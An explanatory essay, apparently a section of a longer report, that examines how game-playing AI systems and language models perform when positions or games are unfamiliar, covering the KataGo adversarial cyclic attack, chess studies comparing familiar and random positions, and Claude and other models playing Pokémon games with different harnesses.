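KataGo's opponent led it into an unfamiliar position, whereas a car trained by imitation can drift into unfamiliar situations through its own small errors. In the game described above, KataGo was winning easily until move 189, but its opponent had spent most of the game making the position dangerous.

The difference matters for estimating how often a system will fail. Let r be the chance that a game reaches a weak region, and c the chance that the program then loses because of it. The program loses a fraction r·c of its games this way. An adversary pushes r close to 1. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic adversary had set up a loop, or a loop with one stone missing, even in ten games that it lost. Its win rate therefore mainly measures c against an opponent trained to exploit the weakness.

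In ordinary play, r is much smaller. If one game in 10,000 reached such a position and c were 97%, KataGo would lose about one game in 10,300 because of the weakness. The true share of games lost could be lower, because most opponents would not know how to exploit the loop. Wang and colleagues describe cyclic groups as very uncommon in normal play. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

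The attack therefore shows that self-play can leave a severe weakness in unfamiliar positions, but its win rates do not measure how often KataGo would reach those positions without an attacker. The weakness may hardly matter to someone using KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but when someone relies on it against a determined opponent, the opponent largely controls how often those positions arise.

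Not every loss by a superhuman program involves unfamiliar positions. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Shin avoided complicated fighting, protected the lead and won by 11.5 points. The head start and careful play are enough to explain that result.

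## Language models at chess, from known openings to random positions

Unlike KataGo, which learned Go from positions in its own games, a general language model learns chess mainly from what people have published, including millions of recorded games. Those records repeat the popular openings thousands of times, while many middlegame positions appear only once. If familiarity matters, a language model should play the opening well and then get worse, and people noticed this pattern when they began playing chess against these models.

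### Sound openings and serious errors later

An early example is a version of GPT-2 trained on 3.5 million chess games. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports that it played standard openings well and blundered soon afterwards, although its moves were still legal 30 moves into a game. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a 2023 game in which ChatGPT was two queens and a rook ahead by move 33 and close to checkmating the engine Stockfish. ChatGPT then proposed an illegal move, capturing its own queen, and asking it again did not help.

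Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held the August 2025 tournament in which Kimi K2 forfeited its four games. Eight general-purpose models played a knockout, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. They received only text and had no tools or software to check their moves, Chessdom reports. Most games still ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Nearly all began with the Sicilian Defence, which McShane attributes to how much people write about that opening.

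McShane prints one game from the final, between o3 and Grok 4. For ten moves, both models followed a well-known line of the Sicilian. On move 12, o3 gave away its queen. On move 16, Grok 4 blundered and lost its own queen, and it resigned at move 54.

Games like this are weak evidence about what causes the decline. On move 3, hardly any legal move loses a queen, but by move 12 the pieces are in contact and a careless move can do serious damage. A player who was equally careless throughout would also appear to get worse after the opening.

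GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, was an early exception because it kept playing legally after games left the known openings. It could play chess when given the record of a game and asked to predict the next move. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, had it play a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without breaking the rules.

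Carlini also gave the model chess puzzles preceded by either the moves of the real game or a legal but absurd sequence that led to the same board. The model did only half as well with the absurd sequences. The difficulty of the positions cannot explain this, because the boards were identical.

Carlini offers two explanations. The model predicts text, so after a record full of senseless moves it may predict the sort of move a weak player would make. Alternatively, the strange record may have made it lose track of the board. The record is unfamiliar but also looks like a history of mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of something like self-conditioning.

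### Three sets of chess positions

Pleiss and colleagues removed the history altogether. They gave each model one position at a time, written as a line of text that lists where every piece stands, and asked for the best move. Neither earlier mistakes nor a long context could affect the answer. Each of their three sets contained 500 positions:

- Familiar positions, which met the threshold of 1,000 occurrences in a database of more than 2.7 million games, all came from the opening.
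- Random-move positions, the intermediate class, arose when each side made ten random legal moves from the start of a game.
- Scattered positions had their pieces on random squares.

To measure the quality of a move, the researchers used centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. If V is Stockfish's evaluation of the position for the player who is moving, the loss is

min(max(0, V before the move − V after it), 1,000)

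The best move has a loss of 0. A move with a loss below 10 is practically as good, and one with a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers gave illegal moves the maximum loss of 1,000, the same as moves that allow checkmate.

They tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, each at its lowest reasoning setting:

| Positions | Gemini: illegal moves | Claude: illegal moves | Gemini: average loss | Claude: average loss |
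|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% | 14.0 | 34.8 |
| Random-move | 8.2% | 17.0% | 207.2 | 434.1 |
| Scattered | 51.6% | 72.0% | 728.6 | 829.7 |

One baseline was Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a chess engine built around a neural network that learned by self-play. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves and lost 25.1 centipawns on average. The other baseline picked a legal move at random. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in September and October 2025 with little or no reasoning. All three did worse than the random player, except for GPT-5 in familiar positions.

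The penalty for illegal moves accounts for part of that result, so Pleiss and colleagues also compared legal moves alone. By that measure, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move in familiar positions, about a quarter of what random moves lost. In scattered positions, the legal moves of all three GPT models were no better than random.

### How much the illegal moves prove

The fall in move quality may be partly due to some positions being harder than others. The chess engine Lc0's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of almost 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss in scattered positions was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones. The two ratios are similar, although Lc0 plays far better in every set. Lc0 is an imperfect control, since scattered positions are also unlike the games it learned from.

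Illegal moves are stronger evidence, since the rules never change. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who knows the rules should be slower on a strange board but no more likely to break them. They cite an experiment in which chess experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. The players took longer, but their error rates stayed below 1%. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their own three sets.

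Even so, the same rules can be harder to follow in some positions than in others. When a player's king is under attack, or in check, the only legal moves are those that end the attack. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions, 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, these checks account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions.

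Leaving out positions with a check shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate was then 32.7% in random-move positions and 51.7% in scattered ones. Every other model also made illegal moves more often in scattered positions.

Claude's 72% also partly reflects whether it followed the instructions about format. The prompt asked only for a move and a short justification, but Claude wrote out its reasoning, and in 200 of the 500 scattered positions its answer was cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens. Across all three sets, 14.4% of its answers contained no correctly written move, and most of these had been cut off. Excluding the cut-off answers, its rate of illegal moves in scattered positions was 54.3%. That isn't a fair estimate either, because the model probably wrote most about the positions that were hardest for it.

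The random-move positions give the fairest comparison. They have nearly the same number of pieces as the familiar ones, few involve a check, and only one of Claude's answers on them hit the limit. Yet Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2%, and Claude's from 2.2% to 17%. Random-move positions allow more legal moves, 31 on average against 26, which may create more chances to go wrong. But in a separate set of games, illegal moves were at most about twice as common in positions with over 30 legal moves as in those with fewer, so the extra legal moves are too few to explain a rise of about eightfold or more.

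This is good evidence that an unfamiliar board alone can make a language model break the rules when it has little room to reason. The implications for the later part of a game are less clear, because the random-move positions come from move 11 and the scattered ones would hardly ever arise in play.

Positions also do not become steadily less familiar as a game goes on. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong engine players and checked at each move whether the position was in the database or had at most seven pieces left. Engines have solved all positions that small, and the solutions are published in tables. The share of positions that met either condition was high at the start, lowest around move 30, and rose again from about move 49. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of errors, errors should peak in the middle of the game and then become rarer. The late rise may matter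 little for a language model, because each solved position appears only once in the tables and the model may never have seen it.

### What extra reasoning changes

Pleiss and colleagues found that raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from the lowest to moderate reduced its average loss over all three sets of positions by 72%. At the moderate setting, it lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move in familiar positions, comparable to a strong human player, and 298.8 in scattered ones, about the value of a knight or bishop.

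The ratio of the loss in unfamiliar positions to the loss in familiar ones rose from about 16 to about 25, which the researchers describe as a wider relative gap, but the absolute gap shrank from roughly 795 centipawns to 287. The ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions was already small and fell by a larger percentage than the loss in unfamiliar ones. The fall in absolute losses matters more to someone who relies on the system in unfamiliar positions.

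Reasoning helped most with following the rules. The models gave every move in two notations. In the notation that chess programs use, GPT-5's illegal moves fell from 21% to zero in random-move positions and from 65% to 12.4% in scattered ones. Nearly all the remaining errors involved checks. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules in 21.9% of scattered positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. Many of the illegal moves at the lowest reasoning setting therefore came from failing to apply the rules without working through the position, rather than from not knowing them.

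Pleiss and colleagues take a more pessimistic view, partly because each token of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions. Dividing the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens GPT-5 used gave 22.5% per thousand tokens in familiar positions, 7.2% in random-move positions and 3.8% in scattered ones. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what the model has memorised.

The reduction in loss per thousand tokens can't support that conclusion, because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per scattered one. Loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play in the scattered positions would have scored only 5.9% per thousand tokens. Reasoning reduced loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in the moderately unfamiliar random-move positions, and 65% in the extremely unfamiliar scattered ones.

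### Errors by move number in real games

If late positions cause more errors in actual play, the rate of illegal moves should rise with the move number. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had 13 language models play hundreds of complete games and found the opposite:

| Moves into the game | Illegal moves | Answers with no readable move |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–40 | 5.38% | 7.91% |
| 40–80 | 3.18% | 6.71% |
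| 80–120 | 1.90% | 5.96% |
| 120–160 | 1.41% | 5.83% |
| Over 160 | 1.79% | 3.69% |

Liu and colleagues think this is probably because endgames are simpler. With 24 or more pieces on the board, 5.5% of attempted moves were illegal, compared with 1.6% with 12 or fewer. Most models received a list of the legal moves, so an illegal move usually meant the model had failed to choose from the list.

Selection probably contributes too. About 31% of the games ended because a model failed to produce a legal move after several attempts. The models that make the most errors therefore drop out early, so the figures for late in the game come mainly from more reliable models. Ord's footnote describes the same effect.

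The bands are also too wide to test the original observation. The first covers the whole opening and much of the middle of the game, so a jump in errors after move 10 would not show up. These games are evidence against a steady rise in illegal moves over a game when a model can see the board and the list of legal moves, but they do not rule out a sudden drop in performance when the known opening ends.

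The same project gives clearer evidence about memory. In "blindfold" mode, the models did not receive the current board and had to work it out from the moves so far. Liu and colleagues compared this with the normal mode on identical positions, without a list of legal moves:

| Model | Legal moves with the board shown | Legal moves from the record alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
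| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |

Since the positions were the same, neither their familiarity nor their difficulty can explain the drop. The drop also grew as conversations got longer. DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after 72 turns on average, and its illegal ones after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129. When asked to write down the board in 100 blindfold positions, DeepSeek-R1 got five right and Doubao got one.

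Not all models without a reasoning stage followed this pattern. GPT-4.1 played legal moves about equally often with and without the board, and the length of the conversation made no difference. Liu and colleagues found that in its blindfold answers, it mostly continued from the last move instead of reconstructing the position.

Forgetting is therefore a proven cause of late illegal moves when a model has to follow the game through a list of moves. It may well explain why ChatGPT tried to capture its own queen on move 33, but it cannot explain the results of Pleiss and colleagues, whose models were given each board in full.

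### A specialised model that keeps to the rules

Some models of this general type can handle unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to play only chess. The model has 270 million parameters and learned by behaviour cloning, imitating Stockfish's preferred move in each of about 528 million positions. It receives only the current board, so it does not need to keep track of earlier moves, and it does not search ahead.

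The researchers controlled the training data, so they knew which positions were familiar. They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can occur in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The tests included such positions, as well as starting positions with the back row in a different order.

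| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled back row | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last row comes from artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks. The model still made a legal move nine times out of ten, but its choices were very poor. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

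In the middle rows, a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily bad. There are usually several good moves at the start of a game, so the model matched Stockfish's first choice in only 22.7% of the positions with a shuffled back row, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8%. Puzzles with a single good move are a fairer test. The model completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with piece combinations missing from its training.

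Mészáros and colleagues also tested the model on whole games of standard chess and Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. This makes memorised openings useless, but the rules are otherwise almost the same. In six-player tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, the model finished third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. Against people and programs on the website Lichess, its rating was about the same in both games, at 1,550 and 1,571.

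The researchers suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of their memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way in both games. How much unfamiliarity appears to hurt the model's play therefore depends on the opponent. A comparison with people alone would have suggested that the model played no worse after leaving standard openings.

The model did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last in the tournament and had a Lichess rating of 1,178. Its training had rewarded Black only for checkmate. The later version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

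Small differences in the rate of legal moves also add up over a game. In the tournaments, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If each move within a variant had the same independent chance of being legal, the chance of 40 legal moves in a row would be about 97%, 77% and 19%.

This model is a useful counterexample to the idea that transformers only match known positions, but unlike a general language model, it was trained on hundreds of millions of boards in a single format. Most of its unfamiliar tests also changed only one feature of ordinary chess, while Pleiss and colleagues' scattered positions changed almost everything at once.

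### How the choice of training positions matters

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained several versions of KinGPT, a much smaller model with 25 million parameters. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and another from 54,681 positions from games Stockfish played against weakened copies of itself. Tang gave these two versions puzzles that require checkmate within one to three moves. None of the exact test positions was in the puzzle training set.

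The version trained on puzzles made legal moves in 98.5% of positions and found a correct move in 81.7%. The version trained on games made legal moves in 28.3% and found a correct move in 2.2%. Both were trained to choose the best move under the same rules. Tang concludes that the type of position in the training data is a dominant factor in whether a model can produce legal moves.

The experiment can't establish that, because the two training sets also differ in size by a factor of about 244. The version trained on games processed 25 billion characters in total, while the one trained on puzzles processed 500 billion. The games version therefore saw each of its few positions about 12 times as often, which would encourage memorising them instead of learning general rules. A third version, trained on both sets, made legal moves 99.5% of the time, but that result doesn't separate the effect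 of the type of position from the effect of the number either. Training a model on 54,681 puzzle positions would separate them.

### Full games in 2025 and 2026

Chess ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated S of

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.91. Ratings from separate leaderboards are not directly comparable, because each depends on its own pool of opponents.

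In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Failures to follow instructions, such as not submitting a valid move, ended 24.4% of games for reasoning models and 71.9% for the others. o3 won every game at its medium setting. At its low setting, it reached a rating of about 758 against a chess engine.

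The harness had a large effect on these results. Normally, the models had to use separate commands to see the board, list the legal moves and make a move. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and left only the command to move, o4-mini's score at its low setting against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. A model can therefore fail to finish a game for reasons unrelated to how familiar the position is.

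Liu and colleagues reported in September 2025 that no language model had won a single game against Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Models have improved since then. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard of Kaggle's Game Arena in February 2026. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the leaders of another leaderboard in April 2026 as Gemini 3 Pro, rated 1,810 on its "continuation" test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 1,869 on its "reasoning" test. Neither leaderboard shows whether these models still get worse once they leave known openings, because a rating combines all the moves of a game.

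Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) comes closer to testing play after an unfamiliar opening. Each position has one best move and comes from a simulated game that began with six random moves by each side. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced human players, given samples of about 20 puzzles, solved between 40% and 75%, so the puzzles are hard for people too. Without a matching set from normal openings, the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the random start.

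The highest recent rating belongs to Queen, a hybrid that researchers at Princeton released in October 2026. It is a language model with 4 billion parameters that reads the output of a neural network from Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2,697 and the network alone 2,987. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. A model trained without the network from the start might do better than 514, but Queen's strength clearly comes from a network that learned chess by self-play.

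## Claude playing Pokémon games it had and had not read about

In *Pokémon Red* and its many sequels, the player walks around a map, catches and trains creatures, and wins eight badges by beating gym leaders before facing the final opponents. A language model must make thousands of decisions to finish, far more than in a game of chess. The main story is nearly the same in every playthrough, and fans have filled the web with walkthroughs, so a model trained on them can predict what comes next. Fans also make new games with the old software, so the same model can play one game it has read about and another it hasn't.

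### What the harness supplies

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness in these games into four parts: the instructions, specialised helpers for jobs such as battles, reusable routines such as a pathfinder, and a memory that outlasts the context. Its barest version has almost none of this and gives the model a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible tiles and a set of buttons.

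In Claude's public runs on *Red*, the harness also read facts such as the player's location from the game's memory and gave them to Claude as text. It provided a tool for walking to a chosen tile, files for notes and, for a time, a second copy of Claude that criticised the first.

*Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous developer who ran three companies' models on *Red*, shows why early models needed such help. They kept trying to go through walls without a coloured overlay marking where the player could walk, and they made up the current town's name when no label gave it.

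Results from different harnesses are therefore hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished *Red*. But people kept improving Gemini's harness, which included helpers for pathfinding and boulder puzzles. GPT-5.1 later finished *Pokémon Crystal* in 9,454 steps with the help of a small map. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that isn't a language model. It picked from a list of options and finished in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck.

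Karten and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the harness. On *Pokémon Emerald*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of the milestones with the bare harness, at a median cost of $215. With a harness it rewrote as it played, it reached all of them for $130. Flash-Lite, the weakest model they tested, did worse with the self-written harness than without it.

### Claude on Pokémon Red from 2025 to 2026

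David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, tries the game with each major new model, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. The public stream began in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Research Notes*, the models usually failed to find the stairs out of the opening bedroom at first. They headed for the bed or a plant instead, and typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before they came across the stairs.

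The first famous obstacle was Mt. Moon, a cave between the first and second gyms. Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, reports that Claude took 78 hours to get through it on the second run, while *Research Notes* gives 69 hours for the first passage. Bradshaw says an average person finishes the whole game in about 26 hours, though commenters objected that this figure comes from experienced players and leaves out those who gave up. The run ended after 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill.

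On the third run, Claude lost a battle in Mt. Moon and woke up in an earlier town. It wrongly concluded that it had already beaten the cave and deleted its notes on the route. When it reached Cerulean City, on the far side, it marked a house as explored without looking at the back half, so it missed the way out of the city for days. By spring 2025, it had gone into Mt. Moon, gotten stuck and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times.

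All of this happened in the first part of one of the best-documented games in the world, so poor vision and bad notes explain it better than a move from easy, familiar situations to hard, unfamiliar ones does.

The next four Claude models reached the old sticking points faster but got no further in the story. Claude Opus 4.5, which took over in late 2025, did get further. Viewers who followed the stream recorded roughly how many steps it spent at each obstacle, where a step is one round of reasoning followed by one or more button presses:

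| Obstacle, in the order Opus 4.5 passed it | Steps |
|---|---:|
| Mt. Moon | 1,000 |
| First attempt to enter the fourth gym | 8,000 |
| Silph Co., an office tower | 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |

These numbers look more like late failure, but walkthroughs cover the later places too. At Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed a key card on the floor, and it tended to ignore objects on the floor or mistake them for people. In the mansion, it had to keep track of which switch moved which barrier, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. The later puzzles are also harder in themselves. Nobody has timed people at each obstacle with the same harness, so we can't tell from the step counts how much is due to harder puzzles and how much to a less reliable player.

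Opus 4.5's own failed attempts may have made the fourth gym harder for it. It circled the building for about four days, looking for a way through and trying to cut through the roof. It then left, spent 13,000 steps on other tasks, came back and found the right tree to cut almost at once. Its training data had not changed, but its context no longer held days of failed attempts. This is one case, and the model may have been lucky the second time.

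Opus 4.5 was still stuck after 230,000 steps in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Some viewers thought it got stuck because it couldn't see the switches, but another watched it notice them and dismiss them as decoration.

Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. Better vision is the most likely reason, but the new harness also let the model zoom in, store screenshots and press more buttons per step. Opus 4.7 also happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier versions had used to escape from caves, losing their progress each time. Nobody seems to have run Opus 4.6 with the same tools.

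### When remembered facts mislead

According to *Research Notes*, Claude spent hours of its time in Mt. Moon searching a blank rock wall for a nonexistent path around the cave. A viewer traced the idea to Claude's correct knowledge that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. Claude seems to have inferred from this that it could stay on Route 4 the whole way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar problem in *Blue*, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A thirsty guard blocks the road. In the remakes, the player has to bring the guard some tea, but the original has no such item. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. Its instructions for the second run were to play like a newcomer and disregard what it knew.

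Claude Opus 4.7 walked past the building in Cerulean City where players heal their creatures, even though it had "Poké" written on it. The roof was blue, and in later games a blue roof means a shop.

In each case the model took a fact that was true of a neighbouring game or place and applied it where it was false. This kind of unfamiliarity is easy to miss, because almost everything on the screen matches the training data. It can also waste more time than ignorance would, since a player who had never heard of the tea would not have searched for it.

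The opposite fault, trusting a false statement in the context too much, is at least as common. All three models in *Research Notes* knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town. They still mistook an assistant in the laboratory for Oak, trusted that mistake over their own correct knowledge, and spent hundreds of actions trying to continue the story from there. OpenAI's o3 recorded the wrong position for three items on a table and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions, although the items were in plain view.

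Google's report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that spreads through a model's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. The most extreme case comes from Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who builds harnesses. A small model wrote in its notes that "All movement directions fail", then followed the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu had to abandon the run. One early mistake is enough to cause this, even in a familiar situation, if the harness keeps showing it to the model.

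### Claude Fable 5 in a game it knew

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported that it had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, the 2004 remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone. The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps or attempts, so Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, built a similar harness and made it public.

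Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its notes, and could press a short sequence of buttons. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the history, while the notes stayed. Its instructions were not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns.

Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. Hu at first took this as a successful replication, but then read the logs. On turn 78, the model had written in its notes that it planned to go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. In the game, players first learn of the parcel when a shop clerk hands it over, which happened on turn 219.

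This is unusually good evidence of recall because the item's name can't have come from the screen, even though a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. The game was also in a Chinese translation, but the notes were full of the official English names.

Recall helped more in some parts of the game than in others. The model had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest, an early maze, by turn 679 but didn't reach the next city until turn 1,381. That stretch took up 39% of the turns before the first badge. The model spent some of those turns catching a Pikachu, but it seems that even when a model knows a game's plot, it still has to work out much of its route from the pictures.

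Hu repeated the test in August with *Pokémon Sapphire*, which is set in a different region. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model again wrote down story events long before they happened, including a robbery and a series of errands that follow the first badge. The model called the game *Ruby* throughout its notes. *Ruby* is the sister version, with a different team of villains. The model hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma" and never checked which game it was in.

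Fable 5 won its first badge in *Sapphire* on about turn 1,110, taking about 38% fewer turns than in *FireRed*. Hu mainly credits two changes to the harness. Fable 5 could now decide for itself what to put in its notes, and the instructions no longer advised short button sequences. It pressed an average of 4.26 buttons per turn, up from 3.34, so the difference in total presses was smaller. It needed roughly 4,700 presses to win the first badge in *Sapphire* and 6,000 in *FireRed*, or about 21% fewer.

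Two other runs suggest that detailed knowledge of the map matters. In Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 knew the outline of the story and expected the parcel, but it didn't know whether the laboratory lay north or south. After 1,999 actions, it was halfway through Viridian Forest, about where Fable 5 had been after 700.

However, Kimi K3 is a different and much cheaper model, and it also made a mistake when rewriting its notes. It left out that it had already delivered the parcel. It then searched for the parcel again for a few hundred actions, until it inferred from the creatures it owned that the opening of the game must be over.

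The other run used Fable 5 on *Crystal*. The model knew the main errands but never got past Route 29, an early road, in 763 turns. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a game is. But the *Crystal* run is a weak comparison, because the game restarted during the session and the turns were split across three failed passes of only about 250 turns each. In *FireRed*, the model needed up to 219 turns to cross the first road and collect the parcel.

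### The same model in a game it did not know

For a better test, Hu needed a game without walkthroughs in the training data. *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket* is a fan-made game built on *FireRed*, in which the player works for the villains. The Chinese translation that Hu used came out in January 2026. In Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, Fable 5 again had 2,000 turns, with only screenshots and its notes:

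| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Furthest point | First badge, then Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

In the game it had not read about, Fable 5 covered about a third as much of the game, measured by human playing time, and wrote 80% more to do it. It still learned the menus and worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. After losing to another recruit, it trained and won the rematch. The share of repeated screens hardly rose, so it wasn't just pressing the same buttons over and over.

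Claude's main difficulty was finding its way. On turn 456, it stood in front of a healing centre and walked on. On turn 1,570, it received an errand involving that building and wrote the location in its notes, but then went back to its base. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the town was.

This was a failure of memory as well as a result of unfamiliarity, and the two are hard to separate. If the model forgot where a town was in *FireRed*, it could still recall the location from training. In the new game, it had only its notes. A weak memory therefore does more harm when the model lacks prior knowledge, even if the memory works no worse. Fable 5 updated its notes about as often in both games, 68 times in *FireRed* and 66 in the new one.

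### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity

Hu presents the table as a rough estimate of how much memorised walkthroughs help, but says it isn't a clean experiment. There was only one run per game, and such runs can vary a lot. The new game also opens in a warehouse maze that Hu considers much harder than the first town in *FireRed*. The estimate of human playing time allows for some of this extra difficulty, but a maze that takes a person ten extra minutes may take a model with poor spatial reasoning hundreds of turns.

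The blockage count is the number of times the model wrote the word "blocked", because the harness couldn't detect real collisions. The count was 3.4 times higher in the new game, but the model also wrote much more. The rate per thousand output tokens roughly doubled, from about 0.5 in *FireRed* to about 1.0 in the new game. Hu also estimates that the model completed 10% of the story in *FireRed* and 1% in the new game. That tenfold gap is larger than the threefold one mostly because the new game is much longer.

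The harness may not have been identical either. Hu calls it the same, but Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a change to the rule about notes after the *FireRed* run, and the button advice was gone by the *Sapphire* run. The fan-made game was played later still, so that run probably used the revised harness.

If so, *Sapphire* is the fairer comparison. The revised harness should have helped in the new game, yet Fable 5 still got much less far than it did in *Sapphire*, where it reached the second gym leader. This strengthens the case that prior knowledge helped. The increase in output is smaller in this comparison, however. Fable 5 wrote 80% more in the new game than in *FireRed*, but only about a third more than in *Sapphire*, because the *Sapphire* run had already produced 34% more output than the *FireRed* run.

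The new game was also only partly unfamiliar, because it has the same controls, battles and creatures as *FireRed*, and the player's base is a building from the original. At one point, the model used prior knowledge of the original building, which has doors with passwords, in its reasoning. Games built from scratch to be unfamiliar, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, avoid this overlap.

Fable 5 was slow in the fan-made game from the start, so even a perfectly matched pair of runs would measure only how much prior knowledge helps over a whole run. The comparison couldn't show that performance falls at the point where familiar material runs out. Testing that would require a game that follows the known version for several hours and then departs from it, with a second run on the unaltered game as a control.

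Hu has announced a test close to this but has not yet published any results. It uses *FireRed* with the same graphics and rules but a secretly rearranged map, so that the model's memory of the geography becomes a handicap. If Hu has rearranged the whole map, the test will separate knowledge of the map from the difficulty of a new game much better than the fan-made game did. If Hu left the first few towns in place and moved only the later ones, the test could also show whether the error rate jumps when the model's memory stops matching the screen.

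## ARC-AGI-3 games that no model had seen

Hu's fan-made Pokémon game still overlapped with games that the model had read about. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems learn new things, set up its own studio to make games unlike any that already existed. It released them in March 2026 as a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. No level of these games is in the training data, so if a model passes level 1 and fails level 2, a move from familiar to unfamiliar material can't alone explain the failure.

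### How the games work

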